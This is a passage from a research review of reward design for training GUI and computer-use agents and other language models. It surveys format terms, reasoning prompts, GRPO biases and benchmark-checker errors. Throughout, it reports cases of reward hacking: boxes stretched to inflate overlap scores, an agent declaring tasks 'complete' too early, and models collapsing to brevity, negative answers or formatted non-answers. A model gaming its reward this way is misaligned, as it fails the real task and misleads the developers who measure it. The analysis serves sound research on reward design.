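*GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) dropped reasoning from the start, using a prompt that asks only for the coordinates of a box in JSON. Its 3-billion-parameter model, trained on about 17,000 examples, scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. InfiGUI-R1, a model of the same size that reasons before answering, scored 87.5% and 35.7%. The two systems also differ in their training data, rewards and training algorithms, so the comparison does not show how much the prompt contributed.

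*GUI-G1* bases its case against reasoning on an analysis of InfiGUI-R1's replies. The longer the model reasoned, the less often it found the right element, especially when the target was text. Accuracy rose with the number of image tokens. Among screenshots of similar size, accuracy was lower when instructions and reasoning made up a larger share of the input and output. Zhou and colleagues conclude that locating an element is closer to quick visual recognition than to working through a problem.

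Harder questions could produce the same pattern, because a model may write more when it cannot find the target. Lu and colleagues gave this explanation when accuracy fell with reasoning length in their tests. Grouping screenshots by size does not rule it out, since two screenshots of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Separating the two explanations requires giving the same questions to models with and without reasoning. The comparison of UI-R1 variants did this, and the effect was much smaller than the analysis of reply length might suggest.

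*GUI-G1* also identifies how requiring reasoning could do harm during training. The version of GRPO that many of these projects use divides each reply's contribution to the update by its length. If a wrong reply has an advantage of −1, each token's share is −0.02 when the reply has 50 tokens and −0.005 when it has 200. Long wrong replies are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones. In training, wrong replies got longer and correct ones got shorter. Dividing by a constant instead raised ScreenSpot accuracy from 82.3% to 83.2%. A reply that contains only coordinates has little room to grow, so this bias matters more when the format requires reasoning.

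The published reward for GUI-G1 has no format term. It combines a score for hitting the target with two scores for the predicted box, and the trained model evidently produced readable answers. But when the researchers trained with only the term that compares the box's edges with the true ones, the model failed to produce correctly formatted output. They suspect that this term rewarded poor predictions too much. A model can thus learn the format from an accuracy term alone, but may fail to if the term does not distinguish good answers from bad ones clearly enough.

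These results all concern finding an element that the instruction describes. Reasoning may help more when an agent must decide what to do next in a long task, but Lu and colleagues leave that question open. The GUI-R1 sweep tested such decisions, but every run required think tags.

### Displacement without reward hacking

No model in these experiments raised its format score while its accuracy fell or stayed poor. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 37.30 on the six measures that Luo and colleagues used. Training with equal weights for format and accuracy raised the average to 47.72, a gain of 10.4 points, compared with 12.5 points at the lowest format weight. If the difference is real, the heavier format weight reduced the improvement by about a sixth. Such a reduction is displacement, but a model that was hacking the reward would not have improved so much at the task.

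WildAWM's average rose from 42.84 to 53.42 with the format penalty and to 52.18 without it. The penalty seems to have helped slightly, if at all.

A model could also hack the format term more subtly, without losing accuracy, by leaving the think tags empty or filling them with meaningless text. Empty tags would shorten the average reply. In GUI-R1's training, replies first became shorter and then gradually longer, which does not suggest that the model settled on empty tags. However, reply length cannot show whether the text in the tags affected the action. Testing that would require an experiment that changes or removes the reasoning and checks whether the action changes too.

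The GUI-R1 and WildAWM results are compatible, since a small incentive for valid format could help while a large one slows the learning of actions. Neither experiment tests the full range of incentives on one agent. Luo and colleagues compared only positive weights, on single replies from a small model. Wang and colleagues compared one penalty with none, on long tasks with a model more than ten times the size.

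Testing different format weights in single-step training would take little compute. Lu and colleagues trained UI-R1 in about eight hours on eight consumer graphics cards. Five runs at each of four format weights, including zero, would take about 160 hours on the same machine, or just under a week.

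## Easy credit inside the accuracy term

Two papers report interface agents gaming their rewards, in both cases by exploiting how a program scored the action or the result. No experiment on the format term produced a model that gamed it.

Some parts of the accuracy term are easier than others, and the easiest is usually the action type. About 60% of the steps in *GUI-Libra*'s fine-tuning data are clicks, so a model that always answers "click" gets the type right on most steps without looking at the screen. A model can also learn the action type quickly. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate simulated screens, uses a single-step reward that adds four equally weighted scores: action type, click position, format, and whether the model's explanation names the icon it clicked. Early in training, the type score already averaged 0.98 and the format score 0.95. The researchers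 describe both as syntactic constraints that left the model little to optimise.

That agent had only two types of action, so choosing between them was unusually easy. But points for the action type, like points for format, cancel out once every reply in a group earns them.

### Boxes that shrink and stretch

Some models answer with a box around the target, and the software clicks the centre of the box. A hit reward scores this answer by checking whether the centre falls inside the true box. An overlap reward instead uses the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes.

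Take a button 100 pixels wide and 40 pixels high, and four boxes a model might draw:

| Predicted box | Hit reward | Overlap reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exactly the button | 1 | 1.00 |
| 40 × 16 pixels, centred on the button | 1 | 0.16 |
| 100 × 40 pixels, centred 10 pixels beyond the right edge | 0 | 0.25 |
| 220 × 40 pixels, centred on that same point | 0 | 0.45 |

The hit reward gives the first two boxes the same score, so it does nothing to stop a box from shrinking. Under the overlap reward, a model that has misjudged the position can nearly double its score by stretching the box back over the button, even though a click in the middle of the stretched box would still miss. That box also scores higher than the small one, whose click would have hit the button.

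In the GUI-G1 paper, Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward separately, using 900 examples and eight replies per prompt. They measured box size as the box's width plus height, divided by the screenshot's width plus height. With the hit reward, the boxes shrank and accuracy rose, but overlap fell later in training. With the overlap reward, the boxes grew and overlap rose, but accuracy fell.

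The researchers trace both trends to the replies that GRPO reinforces. Among the boxes a model samples for one target, smaller ones are more likely to capture the core of the target, while larger ones tend to overlap more of it. The hit reward does not reward size itself, so the shrinking looks like trait hitchhiking, in which a property becomes more common because it happens to accompany rewarded replies.

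Zhou and colleagues call both results reward hacking, but for an agent that clicks the centre of its box, only the second qualifies. A small box in the right place still produces a correct click, whereas the overlap reward rose as clicks became less accurate. The exact box earns the maximum from both rewards, so they differ only in which imperfect boxes they reinforce during training.

Adding the two rewards together did not reliably solve the problem, because one of them could still dominate training. The researchers therefore added a third term that compares the edges of the boxes:

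$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{1-d_1}+\frac{1}{1-d_2}+\frac{1}{1-d_3}+\frac{1}{1-d_4}}$$

Each *d* is the distance between a predicted edge and the true one, as a fraction of the screenshot's width or height. If all four edges are exact, the term is 1. The final model used the sum

$$R = R_{\text{hit}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{IoU}} + 0.125\,R_{\text{box}}$$

With the third term, accuracy and overlap both improved, and the boxes came closer to the true size.

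On a screenshot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the four boxes in the table would earn about 1.38, 1.16, 0.18 and 0.23. Any hit earns at least 1 and any miss less than 0.375, so the weights alone guarantee that a working click beats a stretched box. The edge term contributes little to this ranking because it gives all four boxes between 0.97 and 1. Even a box of the right size half a screen away would get 0.67. Of the two misses, the stretched box earns more, so if no reply in a group hits the target, GRPO would still favour stretching, at least in this example.

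GUI-G1 scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot, but this score doesn't measure the effect of the edge term alone, because the final model also answered without reasoning and was trained with a modified version of GRPO.

A simpler remedy is to ask the model only for a point, without a box. Kang and colleagues gained 3.5 points on ScreenSpot when they made that change in GuirlVG. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) trains a family of agents with a grounding reward that checks the format and whether the point falls inside the target. The report tried denser rewards, found similar performance and kept the simple test. The reward must still depend on position. When *GUI-G²* (2025) used random numbers as the reward, accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 fell as training went on.

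### Declaring the task complete

The second case comes from *GUI Exploration Lab*, which trains a 7-billion-parameter model in a simulated tree of invented screens, where clicking an icon opens another screen. A typical task is to get from page 0 to page 6. The agent can click a point or declare the task complete. The researchers trained it first on examples, then with rewards for single recorded steps or for whole live attempts.

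In one live training run, the agent began to declare tasks complete too early or too often. The reward rose rapidly while the average output became much shorter. The researchers explain that the reward depended mainly on the last turn, and a successful attempt normally had to end with "complete". The model therefore learned to output "complete" without learning the clicks that should come before it.

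The four-part reward might seem to explain this because, as written, it gives easy credit for "complete". An agent that declares completion automatically gets the position point, and it gets another point if its explanation says that this is the target page. It can get both points even when the recorded action was a click. A model that always declared completion with that explanation would average at least 2 out of 4.

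But the paper describes that reward only for recorded steps. For live attempts, it specifies a reward of 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise. The reported averages are consistent with this, since training on recorded steps raised the average reward from 3.30 to 3.76, while live training raised it from 0.39 to 0.75. These averages come from the paper's stability tests and may not include the run with the shortcut, but they make it likely that all live training used the 0-or-1 reward. If so, neither a format term nor automatic credit for position caused the problem.

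It is unclear how the agent gained reward this way, because a program that checks whether it has reached the target should give no reward for a false "complete". The agent may have gained legitimately on short tasks, by stopping at the target instead of moving away from it. Or the check may have relied too much on the agent's last reply. The paper does not establish which explanation is right. It plots reward and output length for the run, but not task success, so the evidence for hacking is weaker than in the box experiment, where accuracy measurably fell.

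To fix this, the researchers narrowed the action space so that the agent mostly clicked. Output length then stayed stable and the reward rose gradually. But the narrower action space also removes most of the agent's practice in deciding when it has finished, a skill it would need on a real computer.

In the main results, the agent trained on live attempts completed 17.5% of 2,162 navigation tasks in an unseen part of the environment on the first try, compared with 17.2% for the agent trained on recorded steps and 14.3% for the one trained only on examples. In a separate test on 1,569 steps from real interfaces, an agent from the project chose "complete" in 96% of the cases where that was right, but got only 64% of the clicks right. The 96% could reflect good judgement or a habit of stopping. Distinguishing the two would require the researchers to report how often the agent chose "complete"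 when it should have clicked.

### Credit for actions with nothing to aim

A correct click needs the right action type and the right position. For "wait", "back" or "complete", the right type is enough, and several designs give full credit for the missing position by default. The effect of this default depends on whether the program gives the credit only when the action type is right.

Suppose a model is unsure whether the recorded action is "wait" or a click. It is "wait" with probability *p*, and if it is a click, the model can find the right element 60% of the time. The table leaves out format points, which both replies would earn, and assumes that a click in the wrong place earns no points for position.

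| Rule | Average for "wait" | Average for a click | "Wait" earns more if *p* is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Type plus position, default credit always paid | 1 + *p* | 1.6(1 − *p*) | 23% |
| Type times position, as in the PRO-CUA baseline | *p* | 0.6(1 − *p*) | 37.5% |
| Position paid only if the type is right, as in MobileForge | *p* | 0.68(1 − *p*) | 40% |

If *p* is 30%, "wait" is right 30% of the time and the model's click is right 42% of the time. The first rule still gives "wait" the higher average, 1.30 compared with 1.12. The other two rules give the click the higher average.

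The product used in the baseline of *PRO-CUA* does not distort the choice. It pays only for a complete match, so the action with the higher average is also the one more likely to match the recording. The rule that Liu and colleagues use in MobileForge favours clicks slightly, because a click in the wrong place still earns 0.2 for its type. (The table assumes that MobileForge gives "wait" the full score for its missing argument.)

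The position score for recorded steps in *GUI Exploration Lab* follows the first rule, since it gives credit for any "complete", whatever the recorded action was. The formula for default credit gives models an incentive to exploit it, but no run in these papers shows a model doing so. The agent trained on recorded steps improved from 55 to 64 on the evaluation as its reward rose, which would be unlikely if it had learned to declare completion everywhere.

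Even when the accuracy term multiplies its component scores, a model that can't find the right element is safer choosing an action without arguments, such as "wait". This is reasonable if the goal is to match a recording. But an unnecessary "wait" uses up one of a limited number of steps on a live task, whereas it has no further consequences in single-step training.

### Valid actions that earn nothing

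All these single-step rewards treat the reference action as the right one. *GUI-Libra* calls such rewards partially verifiable. A match is good evidence that an action was valid, but a mismatch may be a mistake or a different way of doing the same thing.

GRPO treats these mismatches alike. Suppose three of eight replies match the recording, two take another valid route and three are wrong. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the matching replies get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The update therefore discourages the two valid alternatives as strongly as the three mistakes.

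*GUI-Libra* proves a bound that connects agreement with recordings to success on live tasks:

$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

*J* is the probability that the agent completes a task of at most *H* steps. *M* is its average probability of choosing the recorded action, and η is its average probability of choosing a valid alternative. The average probability of an invalid action is therefore 1 − *M* − η. *C* measures how much more often certain screens appear in the agent's attempts than in the recordings, and is at least 1. The proof assumes that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action, and that the agent reaches only states that appear in the recordings.

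Suppose an agent on a ten-step task with *C* = 1 chooses the recorded action 80% of the time and a valid alternative 15% of the time. The bound guarantees a success rate of at least 50%. If training then raises agreement with the recordings to 90% but lowers the use of valid alternatives to 5%, measured accuracy rises by ten points while the guarantee stays at 50%. The model has only learned which of several good actions the recording contains. This is another kind of easy credit, and measuring accuracy against similar recordings would not reveal it.

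The bound is loose. With 30 steps and the same 5% of invalid actions, it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. It is useful because it shows that unfamiliar screens and a shift between equally valid actions can make the two measures differ.

*GUI-Libra* tries to limit both by keeping the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which many GRPO projects, including GUI-G1, leave out. The researchers prove that limiting drift also limits *C* and η, and report that the penalty makes scores on recorded steps a better predictor of live success. They also weaken the unreliable updates, which push the model away from unmatched replies. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter agents beat their base models by 15.6 and 12.2 points on AndroidWorld. Those gains also reflect new data and a different fine-tuning method, so they don't measure the effect of the changes to reinforcement learning alone.

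To estimate how often the reference box for a single click is too narrow, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, ran three models' clicks on two working websites and compared each result with that of clicking the intended target. About one in five clicks that the box test rejected had the intended effect on Gitea, a code-hosting site, and about one in three did in an online shop called Oscar. A product's picture and its title, for instance, may open the same page, but the reference box surrounds only one of them. Counting the rejected clicks that worked as correct raised each model's accuracy by about two points.

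Yuan and colleagues tested whether a reward that credits these clicks trains a better model. Using GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, they found no stable gain over the ordinary box reward across three training seeds and four test sets. The trained models already reached the intended result on every held-out item whose target had an exact duplicate. Rejecting valid clicks understated the models' accuracy but apparently did not make them worse at clicking.

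In the same study, changing only the training seed moved ScreenSpot-V2 accuracy by up to 2.6 points. Most comparisons of format rules and reasoning on that benchmark use one run per version and report differences of 2.6 points or less.

### Judging whether a step makes progress

Alternatives may matter more when an agent has to choose its next step in a longer task. *PRO-CUA* replaces the reference action with a process reward model, an AI judge that decides whether a proposed action would advance the task. The judge receives the instruction, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed target marked. It does not receive the result, because the action is not executed during this stage of training.

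In the most controlled comparison, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on the same recorded states with three different rewards. The states all came from the agent's own successful attempts, so the rule-based reward had a reference action for each one. The agent started with a success rate of 27.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. The rule-based reward raised this to 34.7%, and the judge raised it to 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on which model served as judge.

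Matching reference actions therefore produced more than three quarters of the improvement. The remaining two points may come from crediting valid alternatives, though the researchers report only one result for each reward. The references were also imperfect because an attempt can succeed despite an unnecessary scroll, which the rule would then treat as the correct action for that screen. The judge, by contrast, is instructed to reject redundant steps.

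Of the two judges, GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%. The agents trained with them performed almost equally well. *PRO-CUA* attributes this similarity to GRPO, which only compares replies within a group.

The full method also learns from failed attempts:

| Agent and benchmark | Before training | Rule-based reward | Full PRO-CUA |
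|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4B, WebVoyager | 27.5 | 34.7 | 42.4 |
| 4B, Mind2Web-Live | 18.1 | 27.8 | 34.7 |
| 4B, Online-Mind2Web | 16.7 | 29.9 | 28.8 |
| 8B, WebVoyager | 25.6 | 33.8 | 43.2 |
| 8B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.8 | 25.0 | 30.6 |
| 8B, Online-Mind2Web | 12.2 | 26.2 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA wins five of the six comparisons. The smaller agent gained 7.7 points on WebVoyager, nearly four times the gain from changing the reward on the same states, so most of the improvement probably comes from the additional training data. On Online-Mind2Web, the rule-based reward did slightly better for the smaller agent and slightly worse for the larger one. In all these tests, GPT-5 decided which attempts had succeeded, so the scores also depend on its judgement.

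### Errors in the final check

Outcome rewards avoid relying on a single recorded route by checking the result, but the checking programs can also be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 publicly released attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models labelled every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including every one on which the models disagreed.

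They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of cases, the agent had completed the task but the program rejected its solution. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible as set. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct solution rejected | Broken task |
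|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The samples for individual benchmarks are small, but the kinds of error fit how each benchmark works. WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable answers, while agents on AssistantBench, which uses the open web, ran into dead search engines and tests meant to block bots. WorkArena checks specific records in business software, and the audit found no wrong verdicts there.

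*VeriCUA* (2026) found similar errors while testing an AI verifier that explores the computer to check whether an agent has done its task. On live OSWorld tasks, the verifier approved 28 attempts that the official program had marked as failures. The official program was wrong in about 18 of those cases.

If developers used such checks as rewards, neither kind of error would give a model points for work it hasn't done. An impossible task would teach the model nothing, because every attempt would score 0. Rejecting a correct solution would be worse, because GRPO would discourage that solution whenever another attempt in the group passed.

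A program that accepts wrong results would do that, and Dong and colleagues could not estimate how common such programs are because they examined only failures. *Veritas* (2026) ran correct and deliberately flawed solutions through the official checks of several agent benchmarks and found that the checks were more often too lenient than too strict. In Agents' Last Exam, which includes computer-use tasks, the checks for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In τ²-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests with software tools, the checks for 33 of 146 tasks accepted a result that was nearly right. In 24 other tasks, the part of the check that compares databases passed an agent that had done nothing. If developers used that comparison as the reward, an agent could earn full reward on those tasks by stopping immediately.

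## Experiments on other language-model tasks

Mathematics problems, search questions and programming exercises cost less to train on than computer-use tasks, and their answers are easier to check. Researchers have used them for comparisons that nobody has published for interface agents, including training on format alone. In several of these experiments, an easier reward badly damaged accuracy. In the worst cases, though, that reward was for short answers, negative answers or fast programs rather than for correct format.

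### Format as the only reward

An informal test used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 school mathematics problems. One run rewarded the model only for putting a final answer between answer tags, whether or not the answer was correct. Separate runs used accuracy alone and a weighted sum of format and accuracy.

| Reward | Format, before | Format, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
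|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Format only | 0.438 | 1.000 | 0.228 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.335 |
| 0.3 format, 0.7 accuracy | 0.390 | 0.838 | 0.258 | 0.325 |

When format was the only reward, the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Most of this loss came in the first 20 steps, when the format score reached 0.968 and accuracy fell to 0.060. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since the reward reached its maximum while the model got worse at the task.

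The format reward did not penalise right answers, but it may have lowered accuracy indirectly through trait hitchhiking. A reply that goes straight to the tags is less likely to reach the 512-token limit before closing them, so the format reward may have favoured replies with less working.

The last row of the table is closer to how developers train agents, and it shows no clear loss of accuracy from the format term. Accuracy ended at 0.325, compared with 0.335 for the run without a format term, but that difference is too small to interpret with one run per reward and 50 test problems. Formatting can also deteriorate when only accuracy is rewarded. The accuracy-only reward accepted the right number anywhere in the reply, so the tags added no reward and the model mostly stopped writing them.

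Nobody trains interface agents on format alone, but GRPO nearly does so on prompts the model never solves. Training on a set full of such prompts would therefore resemble the first row more than the third.

### A format penalty for a search agent

The strongest evidence against a format term comes from a search agent. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu et al., 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer pairs of questions by searching Wikipedia. At each turn, the agent writes a summary of its findings so far, then either a search query or its final answers, all in specified tags. The software then deletes the earlier text, so the summary has to contain everything the agent needs.

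The standard reward gives one point for each right answer and nothing if the tags don't match. The researchers also tested a format penalty, which immediately ended any turn with the wrong tags and deducted one point. Training converged faster with the penalty, but the agent finished with 0.466 right answers per pair of questions (about 23% of all questions), compared with 0.709 (about 35%) without it. The penalty therefore reduced right answers by about a third, and no experiment on interface agents shows a loss that large from a format term.

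Zhou and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped the agent learn the structure quickly but discouraged it from exploring ways to reason. The penalised agent's longest context per attempt averaged 515 tokens, compared with 640 for the other agent. This difference is consistent with their suggestion that the penalised agent's summaries became less useful, but it doesn't establish the cause.

The agent trained without the penalty started with only about 55% of its actions valid. Around step 150, it began searching less often, yet its reward kept rising. The researchers think it had found a shortcut, since fewer searches meant fewer chances to break the format. After step 200, it began searching more again, and its reward rose more sharply. An outcome reward alone therefore also led to a phase in which the agent put format ahead of content, but the phase was temporary.

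A format penalty could make that phase harder to leave. Suppose an agent would average 0.5 points by answering now. Another search would raise this to 0.6, but has a 10% risk of a format error that ends the attempt. With only the outcome reward, searching is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so it is better than answering now. With a penalty of one point for the error, searching is worth 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44, so answering now is better. The penalty lowers the expected reward of every extra turn on which the agent might make a format error, though it doesn't penalise right answers.

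An interface agent on a long task also risks a format penalty on each extra turn, yet removing WildAWM's format penalty slightly lowered its average score. The agents' different starting points may explain why this result differs from the search agent's. Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned WildAWM on successful attempts, whereas the search agent started from a base model that got the format wrong almost half the time. The risk on each extra turn would therefore have been much larger for the search agent. WildAWM's training also limited the penalty's effect to the turn that failed.

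In the *MEM1* comparison, Zhou and colleagues report only one result for each reward. They also introduced the penalty together with a rule that ended the turn, so either could have caused the loss. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, so GRPO's rescaling of rewards within a group cannot have caused it.

Some developers avoid the question by leaving format out of the reward. In *COPO*, a paper on training models for mathematics, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward only correctness and say that this helps reduce the risk of reward hacking. Their prompt still specifies a format, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. This is a sensible reason for the design, but to show that a format term would make models neglect their reasoning, researchers would need a second run that includes one, as in *MEM1*.

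### Tool calling, where format lost

Tool calling is the closest of these tasks to single-step training on screens, because a program compares the model's call with a reference call. In the GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples. The format term was worth 1 if the reasoning, tool calls and response appeared in the required tags and order. The correctness term ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the reference.

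The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method and tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

Models do not always learn format first. During training, the version in the third row reached a correctness reward similar to GDPO's and higher than ordinary GRPO's, but its format reward never improved.

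Format may not have been the easier term here, even if its rule looks simple. How easy a term is also depends on how often the model already earns it, and the untrained model followed the format in fewer than one in twenty replies. If the rate was similar on the training examples, only about 18% of groups of four replies would have contained a well-formed one, and the rest would have given no signal about format. By contrast, the correctness score was graded, so a partly right call earned more than a wrong one.

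Dividing by the standard deviation probably matters because of groups with nearly equal correctness scores. In such a group, ordinary GRPO magnifies a single format point until it determines the update. Without the division, that point stays small next to the differences of up to six points that correctness produces in other groups. This amplification may be what allowed the model to learn the format at all, although it looks like a defect in the worked calculation.

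Learning the format did not reduce accuracy on the benchmark. Ordinary GRPO reached 76% correct format and was slightly more accurate than the version with 0%. GDPO improved on GRPO in both accuracy and format. It also did so with the 3-billion-parameter model, by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

A model could score 29% accuracy with no correct formatting only because the benchmark accepts tool calls from replies that break the required structure. A strict parser for screen actions would have rejected those replies, so a computer-use agent that neglected the format in this way would have lost its accuracy reward too.

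### A reward for programs that run

The same paper includes a comparison that is relevant to format terms, although it concerns programming. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 24,000 programming problems. The reward combined the share of test cases passed with a point for short programs that passed every test. A second version added a point for any program that ran without compilation or runtime errors.

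That extra point resembles a format point, because a wrong program can earn it by running cleanly. The accuracy term already penalises programs that won't compile, since they pass no tests. The table gives the average share of test cases passed on four sets of problems, with and without the extra point.

| Test set | GRPO, without | GRPO, with | GDPO, without | GDPO, with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
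| Apps | 67.2 | 68.1 | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| Taco | 45.1 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
| Average | 60.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 62.0 |

The term reduced the share of programs with errors, as intended. On CodeContests, for example, that share fell from 14.1% to 3.9% under GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO. The term had a small effect on the average pass rate, raising it by 1.0 point under GRPO and lowering it by about 1.5 points under GDPO.

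Liu and colleagues give only one result for each setting, so chance could explain both changes, but their directions fit the earlier calculations. As crashes become rare, the term varies less and its influence under GRPO fades. GDPO normalises the term separately, so its influence persists as long as any program in the group still crashes. This is mild evidence that GDPO is not automatically the safer choice for a developer who wants to add an easy prerequisite to the reward.

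### A length limit in mathematics

A reward for short answers is easy to earn but can conflict with correctness, because a hard problem may need a long answer. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with either GRPO or GDPO earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps. Its correctness dropped during those steps and then recovered. After about 400 steps, correctness began to decline again under GRPO but kept improving under GDPO.

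They also lowered the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the weight on correctness at 1. The results below are for the 2024 AIME competition, where the untrained model exceeded the limit more often than on their other four tests.

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy (%) | GRPO, over limit (%) | GDPO accuracy (%) | GDPO, over limit (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
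| 1.00 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |

According to Liu and colleagues, a model often focuses on a much easier reward regardless of the weights. The length columns fit this description. Even at a weight of 0.25, the model kept over 95% of its answers within a limit that it had previously exceeded 86% of the time.

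Under GRPO, accuracy rose with every reduction in the length weight, from 50.2% to 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the whole rise equals about one problem, but it is in the direction a designer would want. A model can satisfy the easy length term at every weight and still lose less accuracy when the weight is lower.

The loss of accuracy at equal weights was also confined to this competition. GRPO's average accuracy over all five tests was 68.3%, up from 68.0% before training. The untrained model exceeded the limit on 26% of its answers to the easier MATH test, so it had to change much less there to earn the length reward.

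### When the easier reward took over

Li and colleagues chose rewards that conflict with correctness much more often, and the results were far worse. They trained two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per reply. One easy reward went to any reply under 200 tokens. The other, which imitated a flawed grader, went to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. The table shows pass@4, the share of 1,498 test problems for which at least one of four attempts was right.

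| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 easy reward | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Each term normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |

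When correctness and brevity were weighted equally, the 4-billion-parameter model stopped showing its working. Its replies averaged nine tokens, just enough for an answer. At least one of four attempts was correct 22.0% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a single attempt, so the model was mostly repeating the same guess.

That score is still higher than the 0.076 before training, but the comparison is misleading. The untrained model's replies averaged 497 tokens, close to the limit, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer, and a quick guess scores better than an unfinished solution. The proper comparison is with the run that rewarded correctness alone, which reached 0.634 with replies of 310 tokens.

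With equal weights for correctness and negative answers, both models ended below their untrained scores. They gave negative answers almost every time, as expected from Theorem 1 in the same paper. The damage is clearer in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters because it started from a much higher score, on easier problems. Its pass@4 fell from 0.811 to 0.081, while training on correctness alone raised it to 0.939.

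The same pattern appeared in programming. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 46% of the test problems within four attempts, and 59% after it was trained on correctness. Adding an equal reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds lowered this to 35%. With a threshold of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the figure was 11%, and most of the model's programs exited immediately.

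### Weights that worked for one model and failed for another

Giving correctness nine times the weight of the easy reward protected accuracy in only one of the four mathematics settings. With the negative-answer reward, the 4-billion-parameter model ended with an accuracy of 0.616, close to the 0.634 from training on correctness alone. The smaller model's accuracy collapsed under the same reward and weights, and both models' accuracy collapsed with the brevity reward.

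Li and colleagues then trained the smaller model with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers. A lower weight delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers. This is consistent with GRPO cancelling the weight in groups with no right answer, which a weaker model produces more often.

The successful weighting might not have kept working beyond 500 steps, since a weighting can look safe for most of a run and then fail. In another experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model with equal weights for correctness and negative answers kept pace with the correctness-only run for most of its training. Its accuracy then collapsed to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the correctness-only run.

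For interface agents, this means that a format weight tuned on one model may not suit a smaller one. The published weights of 0.1 or 0.2 came from specific models and data. A developer who copies them to a model that solves fewer of the training tasks will get more groups in which the format reward alone determines the update.

### When separate normalisation helps

MO-GRPO did nothing to prevent the collapses in the experiments of Li and colleagues, but it worked well in the paper by Ichihara and colleagues that introduced it. They trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Standard GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three. In a Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of that model's outputs was a simplified English sentence with no Japanese in it,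 and it scored 0.99 for readability.

With MO-GRPO, the same model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, which judged overall quality and was not used in the training reward, rated the MO-GRPO translations above the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. But for Sarashina, a Japanese model, it rated the GRPO translations above the untrained model's 66.0% of the time, even though measured accuracy had fallen.

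Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which a policy chose among 50 options with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Over five seeds, GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved on all three.

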